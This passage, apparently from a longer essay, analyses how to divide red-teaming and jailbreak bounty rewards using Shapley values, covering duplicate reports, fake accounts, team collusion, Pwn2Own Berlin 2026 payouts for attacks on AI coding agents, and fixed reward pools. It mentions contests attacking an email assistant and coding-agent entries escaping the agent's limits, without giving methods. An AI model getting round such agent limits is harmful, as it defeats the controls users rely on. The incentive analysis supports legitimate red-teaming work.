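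They also refine their rules so that each person receives at least their stand-alone value. This refinement applies only to superadditive games, so it doesn't cover contests with duplicates.

To pay Ben for a duplicate, a company therefore has to take money back from Ana, which seems hard to enforce, pay Ben extra, which raises the total above v(N), or hold some of the money until a closing date. Holding some back is probably the most practical option. The company could still advance the first finder of F1 $3,000 of the $12,000 immediately, and then split the full amount equally among up to four finders without asking anyone for a refund.

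In a contest, the closing date is the end of the contest. In a standing programme, it could be the day the company fixes the flaw, because nobody can find it in the current version after that.

### When one red-teamer is faster

The first-report rule pays the Shapley value on average only if every order of reports is equally likely. Ge and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of Shapley-fairness. The assumption seems reasonable for people who run the same AI tools on the same target and file within seconds of each other, but it is less reasonable when one of them is much better at the work.

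Suppose Ana and Ben both search for F2, each with a constant chance per hour of finding it, and Ana's chance is twice Ben's. In any short period before either has found it, Ana is twice as likely as Ben to be the one who does. She is therefore first two times in three. In general, if red-teamer i finds the flaw at rate λᵢ, the probability that i is first is

λᵢ / Σ λⱼ

where the sum runs over everyone searching. If both eventually find F2, the first-report rule pays Ana $4,000 on average and Ben $2,000, against $3,000 each under the Shapley split. With two rivals who each work at half her speed, Ana would be first half the time. She would then average $6,000 from F1 instead of $4,000.

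The weighted Shapley value that Ginsburgh and Zang mention for museums would give the same shares if the company used these rates as weights. But the company would have to estimate the rates from past results.

The two-to-one advantage assumes that Ana and Ben keep searching until both have found the flaw. In a contest with a deadline, Ana's speed also lets her sometimes find F2 when Ben misses it. The Shapley split already rewards her for this by paying her the full $6,000 in those cases. If q is the probability that Ben misses the flaw before the deadline, Ana misses it with probability q². Her expected payment is then 4,000(1 − q³) dollars under the first-report rule and 3,000(1 − q²)(1 + q) dollars under the Shapley split.

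| Ben's chance of finding F2 | Ana's chance | Ana, first report | Ana, Shapley | Ben, first report | Ben, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | $1,084 | $1,083 | $542 | $543 |
| 50% | 75% | $3,500 | $3,375 | $1,750 | $1,875 |
| 90% | 99% | $3,996 | $3,267 | $1,998 | $2,727 |
| 100% | 100% | $4,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |

For a flaw that is hard to find, the two rules pay almost the same on average, because duplicates are rare. They differ substantially only for flaws that both people are nearly certain to find. A company that adopts the Shapley split therefore still rewards fast searchers, but not for reaching easy flaws first. The table also shows that Ana's expected payment under the Shapley split eventually falls as the contest gets longer, since Ben has more time to catch up.

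These figures depend on the constant hourly chance. If both work through the same list of known attacks from top to bottom, the faster person could be first every time, and the gap would be larger.

### Whether to pay for speed

If a model is already in public use, an earlier report gives the company more time to fix the flaw before an attacker finds it. But the equal split gives red-teamers little reason to hurry. It meets the early-arrival condition because nobody earns more by waiting, but nobody earns less either as long as they file before the closing date. Ana could find F2 on the first day of a month-long contest and earn the same amount by reporting it on the last.

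The first-report rule makes people hurry, but the size of the reward has little to do with how much the report helps the company. If Ana files an hour before Ben, she gets $6,000 and he gets nothing, though the company learned about the flaw only an hour sooner than it would have without her.

A company could instead include time in v. Suppose F2 is worth $6,000 on the first day and loses $200 for each day it goes unreported. A coalition is then worth as much as its earliest report, which is the same "best report" calculation as for reports of different quality. If Ana files on the first day and Ben ten days later, their reports are worth $6,000 and $4,000. They split the first $4,000 equally and Ana keeps the other $2,000, so she receives $4,000 and he receives $2,000. If Ben files an hour after Ana, she gets about $3,004 and he gets about $2,996.

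Each day Ana waits now costs her $200 if she is still ahead of Ben, and $100 if he has already filed. The company has to announce the daily rate in advance, and any rate it chooses will be a rough estimate. Other contests reward order more directly. LLMail-Inject, a contest in attacking an email assistant, gave order bonuses.

If a safeguard is unreleased and the company won't change it until the contest ends, an early report may be worth no more than a late one. The daily rate should then be zero, which gives the equal split. Filing times may also reflect who was invited first or who was awake when the contest opened, which are poor reasons to pay one person more than another.

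### Pwn2Own Berlin 2026

Pwn2Own, a contest in which contestants break into products live on stage, draws their order at random, so all orders are equally likely. The Berlin contest in May 2026 included AI coding agents for the first time. The organiser, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), is a bug bounty programme run by the security company Trend Micro. It listed prizes of $40,000 each for Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and $30,000 for Cursor.

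Under ZDI's written rules, contestants who register for the same category go in a random order. Each gets up to three ten-minute attempts, and the first to succeed against a target wins the listed prize. The contest for that target then ends, unless ZDI has offered prizes for additional winners. If an entry relies on a flaw that the vendor or ZDI already knew about, ZDI alone decides whether to pay less.

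In practice, later contestants did get paid. Childs (2026) explained in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*, on the organiser's blog, that people with an unlucky draw may receive less because "subsequent rounds go down in value". The contest also awarded points, and a new flaw earned full points in every round. Points are easier to award in full than money because they don't have to add up to a budget.

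ZDI uses the word "collision" for an entry whose flaws someone else has already found. As Security Affairs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, Day Three* (2026) explains, a collision can involve only part of an entry. The results that Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, posted on each day of the contest include the following payments:

| Target | First win with new flaws | Later wins with new flaws | Full collisions |
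|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | None | None | $20,000, $20,000, $20,000 |
| Codex | $40,000 | $20,000, $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Cursor | $30,000 | $15,000 | None |
| Windows 11 | $30,000 | $15,000, $15,000, $7,500, $7,500 | None |
| Megatron Bridge (NVIDIA) | $20,000 | $10,000, $10,000 | $2,500 |

Five contestants succeeded against Windows 11, none of them with a collision, and together they earned $75,000. ZDI treated the first new exploit as worth $30,000 and later ones as worth progressively less, so each contestant received their marginal contribution in the order of the draw. If all five were certain to succeed, each could have expected $15,000 before the draw, which is their Shapley value in this game. After the draw, one received $30,000 and two received $7,500 each.

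This game involves different flaws in one product. If ZDI had priced each flaw separately, as in a coverage game, all five contestants would have earned $30,000. Its lower prices for later rounds imply that a second way into Windows is worth less to it than the first, or that its budget is limited.

The results for Claude Code are closer to Ana and Ben's situation. Childs listed four attempts on it in the schedule, each for $40,000. The second turned into an attack on a related product, Claude Desktop, and Childs reported that it earned $10,000 for a previously known flaw. The other three all worked, and all three were collisions:

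- On the first day, a contestant from Viettel Cyber Security used a flaw that Anthropic already knew about.
- On the third day, a team from Compass Security used one that had come up in an earlier attempt.
- Later that day, a contestant from Out Of Bounds used one that somebody had already disclosed.

Each of the three entries earned $20,000, half of the listed prize, according to Childs. A strict first-report rule would have paid them nothing. Neither that rule nor the Shapley value would have required paying for flaws Anthropic already knew about, because reporting them again adds nothing to v.

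The $20,000 payments happen to match an equal split of a $40,000 prize between two people. But a Shapley split would depend on the number of finders, so three people who shared one new flaw would get about $13,333 each, whereas ZDI paid $60,000 for three collisions on a target with a $40,000 prize. The Claude Code and Codex payments suggest a simpler rule, that a full collision earned half of what a new flaw would have earned in the same round. Nobody had won outright against Claude Code, so the prize was still $40,000 and half of it was $20,000. The Codex collision came after a full win had reduced the prize to $20,000, and it earned $10,000.

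ZDI also paid for partial overlap. An entry against Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computer, included a flaw that had come up before and still earned $28,000 of the listed $40,000. This resembles pricing the building blocks of a jailbreak separately. But contestants could not have calculated these reductions in advance from the written rules, which gave no formula for them.

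These results are evidence about software flaws more than about jailbreaks. To win, a coding-agent entry had to run its own code outside the limits the agent was supposed to enforce. ZDI excluded jailbreaks that didn't cross a security boundary, so getting a model to give a harmful answer would have earned nothing.

The draw has another disadvantage for a company that wants early reports. Flaws had to be unpublished and unknown to the vendor, so someone who found one in March had a reason to keep it secret until May. Waiting was risky, though, because someone else could report or publish the flaw first.

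A company that receives written reports has little reason to copy the draw, because it can look at all the reports together and pay the average directly. That way no one's income depends on chance. A draw might make sense only when the shares are too small to be worth paying. If nine people share a $100 finding, the company could pay $100 to one of them, chosen at random, instead of sending about $11 to each.

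Even with a random draw, speed can matter at registration. For the next contest, in Ireland in October, ZDI kept the draw but said it would close registration once it had 80 qualifying entries. It set this cap after what Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, called an "overwhelming amount of registrations" for Berlin. Childs advised people to get in touch early.

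## Fake accounts and copied reports

The equal split pays everyone who reports a flaw, so a red-teamer can earn more by reporting the same flaw twice. Suppose Ana opens a second account and refiles both of her reports from it. F1 now appears to have four finders and F2 three, so each of her accounts receives $3,000 for F1 and $2,000 for F2. Ana collects $10,000 instead of $7,000. The company learns nothing new and still pays $22,000. The extra $3,000 comes from Ben, who drops from $7,000 to $5,000, and Chloe, who drops from $8,000 to $7,000.

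Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, meaning that one person acts under several identities. If Ana uses k accounts to report a finding that m other people also reported, her share of its price is

k / (m + k)

One more account adds m / [(m + k)(m + k + 1)] to that share, so the first fake account adds the most and each later one adds less.

| Ana's accounts | Ana, from F1 | Ana, from F2 | Ana's total | Ben | Chloe |
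|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 | $3,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 | $8,000 |
| 2 | $6,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| 3 | $7,200 | $4,500 | $11,700 | $3,900 | $6,400 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $5,455 | $15,455 | $1,545 | $5,000 |

As Ana adds accounts, her total approaches her stand-alone value of $18,000. Chloe always keeps the $4,000 for F3 because Ana has no copy of it to file.

If nobody else has found a flaw, m is zero and Ana's share is 1 however many accounts she uses. So she doesn't need to guess whether she has rivals, because a fake account earns her money if she does and otherwise only wastes the effort of opening it.

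Ben can open accounts too. If all three red-teamers used two accounts each, they would each receive their original payment but still have a reason to open a third account. Suppose an account takes $100 worth of effort, and Ana and Ben are competing only for F2. Once they have 15 accounts each, neither gains by changing the number, because a sixteenth would bring in about $97 and dropping the fifteenth would lose about $103. Each still receives $3,000 but has put $1,500 worth of effort into accounts, and the company has to read 30 reports of the same flaw.

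In a coverage game, fake accounts are profitable only if they file copied reports. If Ana files F1 from one account and F2 from another, each finding has the same number of finders as before, so her total stays at $7,000.

### Why copies raise the Shapley value

The same thing happens in every submodular game where a copy adds nothing to a coalition that already has the original. Han and colleagues proved that replicating never lowers a player's total Shapley value in such a game, and that the total rises towards the player's stand-alone value as they add copies.

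Ana can gain from a second account because the first of two accounts to arrive tends to come earlier than a single account would. That first account adds everything she has to add, and the other adds nothing. In a submodular game, arriving earlier earns more credit for the same findings.

In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a player adds 3 when arriving first of three, 2 on average when second and 1 when last, so the player's Shapley value is 2. If this player becomes two players, the earlier of them comes first in half of the orders, second in a third and third in a sixth, so the two together get 3/2 + 2/3 + 1/6 = 7/3. Ana adds $18,000 when she arrives first, $3,000 on average when second and nothing when last, so the same change in weights raises her total from $7,000 to $10,000.

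For the general proof, Han and colleagues write the change in player i's total as

Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / (n + 1)! ] × (n − 2|S| − 1) × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of players before the split and the sum runs over the coalitions S without i. The factor n − 2|S| − 1 is positive when S contains fewer than half of the other players and negative when it contains more than half. They match each small coalition with a larger one that contains it and has the opposite weight. A theorem about one-to-one matching, Hall's marriage theorem, guarantees that they can do this for all the coalitions at once. Since i adds at least as much to the small coalition as to the larger one, no pair can make the sum negative.

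Under the Banzhaf value, by contrast, a player's total stays the same when they open a second account. In the three-player example, the weights for arriving first, second and last are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These weights don't change when the player splits in two, so the total stays at 2. A second account halves what each account earns, because each adds nothing to the half of the coalitions that contain the other. With more than two accounts, the total falls. Ana's Banzhaf value is $6,000 with one or two accounts, $4,500 with three and $3,000 with four.

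Han and colleagues also consider a cheat who alters the copies slightly to avoid detection. If an altered copy adds at most ε to any coalition that has another version of it, the alterations raise the cheat's total by at most ε per account. The cheat therefore gains little by rewording a jailbreak, as long as the company recognises it as nearly the same finding. If the company mistakes it for a new one, the Banzhaf value offers no protection, because ε is then the full price of a finding.

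### What immunity would cost

A short calculation shows that no rule can pay the full price, treat finders equally and give nobody a reason to file copies.

Take one finding worth w, and suppose each of its n finders receives f(n). If one of them opens a second account, there appear to be n + 1 finders and the cheat collects 2f(n + 1). This is unprofitable only if

2f(n + 1) ≤ f(n)

A sole finder can receive at most w, so f(1) ≤ w, and each further finder has to cut the individual payment at least in half:

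f(n) ≤ w / 2ⁿ⁻¹

| Finders | Equal split, each | Most that an immune rule can pay each | Most it can pay in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of w | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 25% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 6.25% | 31% |

Efficiency and symmetry require f(n) = w/n, which exceeds the limit with three or more finders. So no rule that satisfies both axioms can be immune to copies.

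The Banzhaf value pays exactly the maximum in the table, because a finder adds w only to coalitions with none of the other n − 1 finders, and these make up 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of all coalitions. Using more than two accounts doesn't increase the payout either. Someone with k accounts collects k/2ᵏ⁻¹ times what they would have collected with one, and this factor is never greater than 1.

As a payment rule, though, the Banzhaf value underpays honest red-teamers. Five who independently find a $10,000 flaw would receive $625 each, and the company would keep almost $6,900. The rule also leaves them open to sabotage. If Ana opens a second account, she still receives $6,000, but Ben drops from $6,000 to $3,000 and Chloe from $7,000 to $5,500. The company's bill falls from $19,000 to $14,500, so a dishonest company could save money by inventing red-teamers. Under the Shapley value, the total is always v(N), so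 the company does not have this incentive.

Han and colleagues propose a "Robust Shapley value" that reduces the weight on small coalitions until copying stops being profitable. For this contest it would pay Ana and Ben $4,000 each and Chloe about $5,333, or $13,333 in total. Chloe would get only about $3,333 for F3, although nobody else found it. The Banzhaf value pays her the full $4,000 for F3 and seems the better choice here.

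The first-report rule avoids the problem by giving up symmetry. It pays the full price to whoever reports the flaw first, so a second account that files a copy later receives nothing.

### What the contest formulas do

Platforms that run audit contests for blockchain software pay for duplicate reports, so they have had to deal with fake accounts and copied reports. They usually reduce the total reward for a flaw as more people report it.

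Under Code4rena's *Awarding*, each of n finders of a high-risk flaw gets 10 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹/n points, and each finder of a medium-risk flaw gets 3 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹/n. The points determine everyone's share of a fixed pool. One of the formula's stated goals is to resist Sybil attacks.

It does so for a sole finder, who gets 85% as many points with two accounts as with one. But someone who has a rival gets 0.425 of the full points with one account and 2 × 0.85²/3 = 0.482 with two, which is 13% more. In general, if the formula multiplies the total by d for each extra report, a second account is profitable when

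d > (n + 1) / (2n)

where n is the number of finders before the split. The threshold is 0.75 with two finders and 0.67 with three, and it approaches 0.5 as n grows. Code4rena's 0.85 is above it whenever there is at least one rival.

Code4rena also gives a 30% bonus to the report it selects for publication from each group. If Ana has one rival and expects the judges to select her report, she gets 5.53 points with one account and 5.54 with two. If she expects them to select her rival's report, she gets 4.25 points with one account and 4.82 with two. The bonus therefore discourages the people who write the best reports from opening a second account but does little to discourage the others.

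Other platforms publish similar formulas, but their documentation is inconsistent. Cantina's *Scoring System* divides the full points by 1 + 0.8(n − 1), so the total paid for a flaw rises with the number of reports, and a sole finder gains 11% by reporting it again from a second account. But the examples on the same page, 4.5 points each for two finders of a high-risk flaw and 2.7 each for three, fit 0.9ⁿ⁻¹/n instead. Cantina's guide for participants gives yet another formula, 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ with no division by n, next to the same example of 2.7 points. The examples probably reflect what Cantina actually pays.

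HackenProof's *[CA] Bounty Distribution Rules* uses 0.9ⁿ⁻¹/n and states that filing the same issue from several accounts doesn't bring in more money. That is true for a sole finder but not for someone with a rival. HackenProof's worked example divides by the number of finders a second time. Under this harsher formula, a second account loses money for someone with one rival but gains about 1% for someone with two.

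The table shows the fraction of a flaw's full points that one person collects, before any bonus.

| Rule | No rivals: one account | No rivals: two accounts | One rival: one account | One rival: two accounts | Total for three honest finders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split (Shapley) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Banzhaf value | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Code4rena | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.482 | 0.72 |
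| Cantina's examples, HackenProof's formula | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Cantina's printed formula | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| HackenProof's worked example | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

With three finders, Code4rena's formula gives out fewer points in total than the Banzhaf value would, but a finder can still gain by reporting the same flaw from several accounts. The formula cuts the total by 15% at the second report, where preventing that gain requires no cut, and then cuts too little for each later report.

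More accounts can bring larger gains. In *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*, the pseudonymous auditor Drastic Watermelon (2025) calculated the gain under the 0.9 formula for up to 19 reports of the same flaw. The gain is largest for a cheat who has two rivals and files from three or four accounts. For a high-risk flaw, this raises the cheat's score from 2.7 points to 3.9. If the cheat uses three accounts, each honest rival's score falls from 2.7 points to 1.3. Code4rena's stronger discount cuts the largest possible gain by about 40%.

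These formulas deter cheating mainly by taking points from a cheat who turns out to have no rivals. Ignoring the bonus, Ana would need to be about 73% sure that someone else had found the flaw before a second account was worth the risk under Code4rena's formula, and about 53% sure under the 0.9 formula. But as Drastic Watermelon points out, some contests judge reports while the contest is still open. Ana could file once, wait for a judge to mark her report as a duplicate, and then file more copies with no risk of being the sole finder. A platform that relies on a discount for duplicates should keep duplicate counts secret until the contest closes.

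The fixed pool also weakens the discount, because a fake duplicate lowers the total number of points and so makes each point worth more money. Suppose a $20,000 pool covers two high-risk flaws, one found by Ana and Ben and the other by Chloe alone. With one account, Ana has 4.25 of 18.5 points and receives about $4,595. With two accounts, she has 4.82 of 17.2 points and receives about $5,593. Her points rise by 13% and her payout by 22%. If the shared flaw were the only one in the contest, the discount would have no effect, and Ana's share of the pool would rise from a half to two thirds, as under the equal split.

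Code4rena's *Historical info* includes payments from a contest that used the earlier discount of 0.9. Four of the five finders of one medium-risk flaw received about $533 each, and the fifth, whose report the judges selected, received about $693. With a second account, one of the four would have collected about $800 in total.

### Teams and combined prizes

Registering as a team is the reverse of splitting one account into several. If Ana and Ben enter as one team, F1 has two finders and F2 has one. The team receives $6,000 for each flaw, or $12,000 in total, instead of the $14,000 they would have received separately. The other $2,000 goes to Chloe. So under the equal split, people who expect to find the same flaws have a reason to hide that they work together.

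Code4rena lists encouraging teams as a secondary goal of its formula. This is the same goal as deterring fake accounts, since the gain or loss from using two accounts instead of one is the same whether one person or two people control them. When only Ana and Ben have found a flaw, the formula gives them a combined 0.85 of the full points if they report separately and 1 if they report as a team. When Chloe has found it too, they get more by reporting separately, a combined 0.482 compared with 0.425 as a team.

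People can earn more by joining forces when a prize requires several people's results. Take the $10,000 prize for ten questions again, where Ana can answer questions 1 to 5 and both Ben and Chloe can answer questions 6 to 10. Separately, Ben and Chloe receive about $1,667 each. As a team, they are as indispensable as Ana and receive $5,000, about $1,667 more than their separate shares combined. Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues use a game with this structure in *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* to show that the Shapley value is vulnerable to collusion.

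A player can also gain by splitting his own reports between accounts, even without copying any. Suppose Chloe isn't taking part, and Ben files his answers to questions 6 to 8 from one account and to questions 9 and 10 from another. Winning the prize now requires all three accounts, so each receives a third, and Ben's total rises from $5,000 to about $6,667. Yokoo and colleagues used such a case to prove that no rule can treat interchangeable players equally, pay out everything and be immune to false names. A rule with the first two properties must give each player a half when there are two and a third when there are three, so the player who splits always gains. Their model doesn't allow two identities to hold the same skill, so it excludes copied reports, which the halving limit covers.

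Changing the rule can't remove both the incentive to merge and the incentive to split. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005) proved in *Merging and Splitting in Cooperative Games* that no rule that ignores players' names is immune to both in all games with a non-empty core. They also gave examples in which players gain by merging and by splitting under the Shapley value. Coverage games with duplicates have an empty core, but the same conflict arises. For a flaw with three finders, a rule immune to both would have to pay two of them the same total whether they report separately or as one team. The equal split pays them two thirds of the bounty if they report separately and half if they report as a team.

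### Checking who is behind an account

If no acceptable rule is immune to fake accounts, the company has to stop them some other way, most obviously by checking identities. Cantina requires participants to pass an identity check, known as KYC ("know your customer"), before it pays them. Code4rena's *Code of Conduct* prohibits alternate accounts, and participants who break the code may forfeit their awards. Code4rena also asks new members to verify an email address and a Discord account, and reserves the right to require KYC if it detects suspicious activity.

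These checks differ greatly in strength. Drastic Watermelon notes that anyone can create more email, GitHub and Discord accounts, but that extra identity documents and tax information are much harder to obtain legally. The company should complete the check before it counts the finders. If an account that never passes still counts, it lowers the payments of honest finders even though nobody collects its share.

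Fake accounts are less of a problem for AI developers than for open contest platforms, because many jailbreak bounties are private or by invitation. A company that has already vetted 50 participants knows they are 50 different people. In a public challenge, it would have to check the identity of everyone who claims a share, which still seems manageable when only a few succeed.

### Grouping accounts by owner

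Sometimes a company has evidence that two accounts belong together but can't prove it. It could then use the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value that the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced for players who belong to groups. The Owen value averages only over orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. In a coverage game, it splits each finding's price equally among the groups that reported it, then splits each group's share equally among the members who reported it.

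If Ana's two accounts form one group and everyone else is in a group of their own, each of her accounts receives $3,500. Her total is $7,000, the same as she would have received with one account. Ben's and Chloe's shares are also unchanged.

The Owen value only works if the company groups people correctly, and people have no reason to declare their groups. Still, a wrong grouping does fairly little harm. If the company wrongly grouped Ana and Ben, they would each receive $6,000 instead of $7,000, whereas if it disqualified them, they would receive nothing. Grouping is therefore a reasonable response to moderate suspicion, such as when two accounts share an internet address and always file the same flaws. However, Chloe would gain $2,000 from the mistake, so the company should be careful about acting on accusations from other red-teamers.

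### Paying for items instead of accounts

Another approach is to ignore accounts and calculate a Shapley value for each contributed item. Yokoo and colleagues show that if the company calculates a payment for each skill and gives each owner the sum for their skills, neither false names nor collusion can change anyone's total. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to training data in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*. They describe a "shell company attack", in which the owner of a dataset splits it among several subsidiaries to raise its total value. Their remedy is to add up the Shapley values of each owner's data points. They prove that this is the only method that meets group versions of the four axioms and keeps a group's value the same however the other owners divide their data.

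This would help a company that values reports by retraining its safeguard, where an owner might gain by spreading different reports over several accounts. It would also remove Ben's incentive to split his answers to the ten-question prize between accounts. If each question is an item, every answer earns $1,000, and Ben gets $5,000 whether he uses one account or two.

It doesn't stop copies. If each report is an item, Ana's second report of F1 is another item, and she collects $6,000 for the two. If each distinct finding is an item, F1 earns $12,000 in total, but the company still has to decide how to divide that among the accounts that reported it. Lee and colleagues mention the copier attack, where someone duplicates existing data, as a separate problem studied in earlier work on individual data points.

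Paying for items can also give people a reason to withhold some of them. Suppose Ben has two different prompts that each answer questions 6 to 10, and the company treats each prompt as an item. If he reports both, either can replace the other, and together they earn him about $3,333 of the $10,000 prize. If he reports only one, he gets $5,000, and the company never learns about the other. *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) removes this incentive by fixing the relative shares of all possible skills in advance. That requires a complete list of possible skills, which a company looking for unknown jailbreaks doesn't have.

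### Discounts for similar reports

A company could also reduce each payment according to how closely the report resembles others. For exact copies, this is equivalent to the contest formulas. A factor of 0.5 for each matching report would deter splitting however many rivals there are, but two honest finders would each receive a quarter of the price, and three would each receive a twelfth. The Banzhaf value gives the same protection and pays each of two finders half the price, and each of three a quarter.

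A similarity discount can cover reworded copies without a firm decision about whether they are the same finding. But it also penalises Ben for independently finding what Ana found. A discount based only on the reports can't distinguish an honest duplicate from a fake one, because their contents may be identical.

### Copies that pass between real people

Identity checks also fail when the second account belongs to another real person. Ana could share her reports with a friend, Dan, who registers under his own name. Both would pass any document check, and together they would collect $10,000, the same amount Ana would collect with two accounts.

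Ana could also do this without a fake account, by sharing her report with someone who is already in the contest. If she gives Chloe a copy of her report on F2, that finding has three finders instead of two. Ana and Chloe together receive $4,000 for it, where Ana alone received $3,000, and Ben's share falls to $2,000. Ana and Chloe can split the extra $1,000 privately.

Basteck and Huettner (2023) prove in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* that a group can't raise its total Shapley value by shifting worth among its own members, as long as the group's total worth and the contributions of outsiders stay the same. If Chloe gave Ana a copy of F3, for example, the two would still receive $4,000 for it, because Ben never had F3 and his contributions wouldn't change. Copying F2 does raise their total, because Ben used to add $6,000 to a coalition with only Chloe and now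 adds nothing.

Basteck and Huettner also show that, with three or more players, equal division of v(N) is the only efficient and symmetric rule that is immune to the second kind of deal as well. But equal division also pays people who found nothing, so it would make fake accounts even more profitable.

Ben might also copy Ana's report without her knowledge, after a leak or a post about it. A late copy earns nothing under the first-report rule, but it earns as much as the original under the equal split. A company that uses the Shapley value therefore has more reason to enforce secrecy during the contest. Code4rena's code of conduct requires participants to keep all submissions confidential until the audit report is public. Cantina requires teams to register before they file any findings and doesn't allow changes to a team afterwards. This stops people from waiting to see what they have found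 before they decide whether to merge.

An AI developer can also check how each person arrived at a jailbreak. If the red-teamers work on a model that the company hosts, its logs contain their failed attempts and the successful one. Someone who found a jailbreak independently will usually have tried earlier versions, whereas someone who received a copy may have entered the finished prompt on the first try. The logs therefore provide evidence about where a report came from, which the value function leaves out. They aren't proof, because a person may have developed the jailbreak on another model, and a careful cheat could replay Ana's failures from Dan's account. The company could announce that it will ask for a record of earlier attempts before it pays anyone for a duplicate.

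## Dividing a reward pool fixed in advance

Efficiency makes the payments add up to v(N), so a company that promises the Shapley split doesn't know what it will owe until the reports are in. Many contests avoid this by announcing a reward pool, a sum fixed before the contest and divided among participants afterwards. Because the pool is set as a budget, it will equal v(N) only by chance.

### When the pool is too small or too large

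If the pool, B, happens to be $22,000 in the running example, the company can pay Ana and Ben $7,000 each and Chloe $8,000 without any adjustment.

If B is only $11,000, the obvious solution is to scale every payment by the same factor:

payment to i = B × φᵢ(v) / v(N)

Ana and Ben then get $3,500 each and Chloe gets $4,000. The company could also add more money, as Anthropic did after its 2025 demonstration, but nobody can count on that.

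The pool may also be too large because the red-teamers found very little. Suppose B is $22,000 and the only finding is F3, worth $4,000. Scaling up would pay Chloe the whole $22,000, and it would pay her the same if F3 were worth $100. One could defend this by arguing that a contest with few findings was probably difficult, but those who searched just as hard as Chloe and found nothing would still get nothing.

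Some contests instead keep unclaimed prize money or carry it over. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, a 2026 contest for AI agents unrelated to red-teaming, offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent with a perfect score and moves that prize to the next year if nobody wins it. Another $150,000 is guaranteed. A bounty could similarly treat B as a ceiling, paying Shapley values in full when v(N) is below B and scaling them down only when v(N) exceeds B.

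### What scaling breaks

Suppose B is $22,000 and a fourth red-teamer, Eva, enters the contest. If she finds nothing, the others get $7,000, $7,000 and $8,000 as before. If she reports a flaw worth $22,000 that is unrelated to theirs, v(N) doubles to $44,000 and everyone is paid half their Shapley value. Eva gets $11,000, while Ana and Ben drop to $3,500 each and Chloe to $4,000, even though those three add as much to every coalition as they did before.

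This violates a condition called strong monotonicity, which the economist H. Peyton Young introduced in 1985. It compares two games, v and v′, with the same players. If

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v′(S ∪ {i}) − v′(S)

for every coalition S without i, then i must receive at least as much in v as in v′. It follows that a player whose marginal contributions are the same in both games must get the same payment in both. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity, a theorem that *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* proves in a new way. The theorem matters here because it doesn't use additivity, which Basteck and Huettner consider less compelling as a principle than the other axioms.

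Scaling can even lower a person's payment when they contribute more. Suppose the pool is $10,000, Ana alone found flaws worth $9,000, and Ben alone found one worth $1,000. Ana gets $9,000. If both also find the same $10,000 flaw, Ana's Shapley value rises to $14,000, but v(N) rises to $20,000 and her payment falls to $7,000.

A different formula wouldn't solve this. Suppose a rule always pays out the whole pool, B, whenever somebody finds something, and pays nothing to people who found nothing. If only Chloe has a finding, she gets all of B, and the same is true of Eva. If they each have a separate finding, their marginal contributions are the same as when each was the only finder. Strong monotonicity then requires the rule to pay each of them at least B, for a total of at least twice the pool. Dividing the pool equally among everyone who signed up would satisfy strong monotonicity, but it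 would also pay people who found nothing.

Scaling also breaks additivity, even when the company combines the pools as well as the findings. Suppose it runs two one-week contests, each with an $11,000 pool, and red-teamers find F1 and F2 in the first week and F3 in the second.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Total, settled weekly | Settled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $4,278 | $0 | $4,278 | $7,000 |
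| Ben | $4,278 | $0 | $4,278 | $7,000 |
| Chloe | $2,444 | $11,000 | $13,444 | $8,000 |

Chloe earns $5,444 more under weekly settlement because she found F3 in a quiet week.

Symmetry and the null player axiom still hold, as does a weaker version of Young's condition that Basteck and Huettner call constrained marginality. Under this condition, a player's payment stays the same if both their marginal contributions and v(N) stay the same. It allows pay to depend on how productive everyone else was, which people may accept in what is openly a competition but is harder to accept if the company has described the payment as the price of a flaw.

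A fixed pool also has the advantage that the company pays the same total however the judges group or rate reports. When a company pays for each finding, it saves money by grouping reports broadly or rating them as less severe. If the judges of a fixed pool split F3 into two findings worth $4,000 each, Chloe's payment rises from $8,000 to about $10,154, and Ana and Ben drop to about $5,923 each, but the company still pays $22,000, so the dispute is entirely between red-teamers. The drawback is that every ruling affects every red-teamer's payment, including those of people who never reported the flaw.

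### Treating findings as claims on the pool

A company could use the bankruptcy model, mentioned earlier for museum passes, instead of scaling. The $22,000 pool is the estate, and the red-teamers are creditors who claim their stand-alone values of $18,000, $18,000 and $16,000.

Barry O'Neill proposed a rule for such problems in 1982. The creditors arrive in random order, and each takes their full claim or whatever is left. Each creditor's payment is the average of what they take over all possible orders. Ana takes $18,000 when she comes first, $4,000 when she comes second after Ben, $6,000 when she comes second after Chloe, and nothing when she comes last. She and Ben each average about $7,667, and Chloe averages about $6,667.

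This looks very much like a Shapley calculation, and it is one. As Yamazaki and Matsui (2025), in *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games*, explain, O'Neill's rule gives the Shapley value of the bankruptcy game, in which a coalition is worth

max{0, B − the claims of everyone outside it}

A coalition is worth what would be left of the pool after everyone else took their claims in full. This game is most comparable to the dual of the coverage game, which has the same Shapley value as the coverage game.

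| Coalition | Bankruptcy game | What the company would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | $0 | $0 |
| Ben | $0 | $0 |
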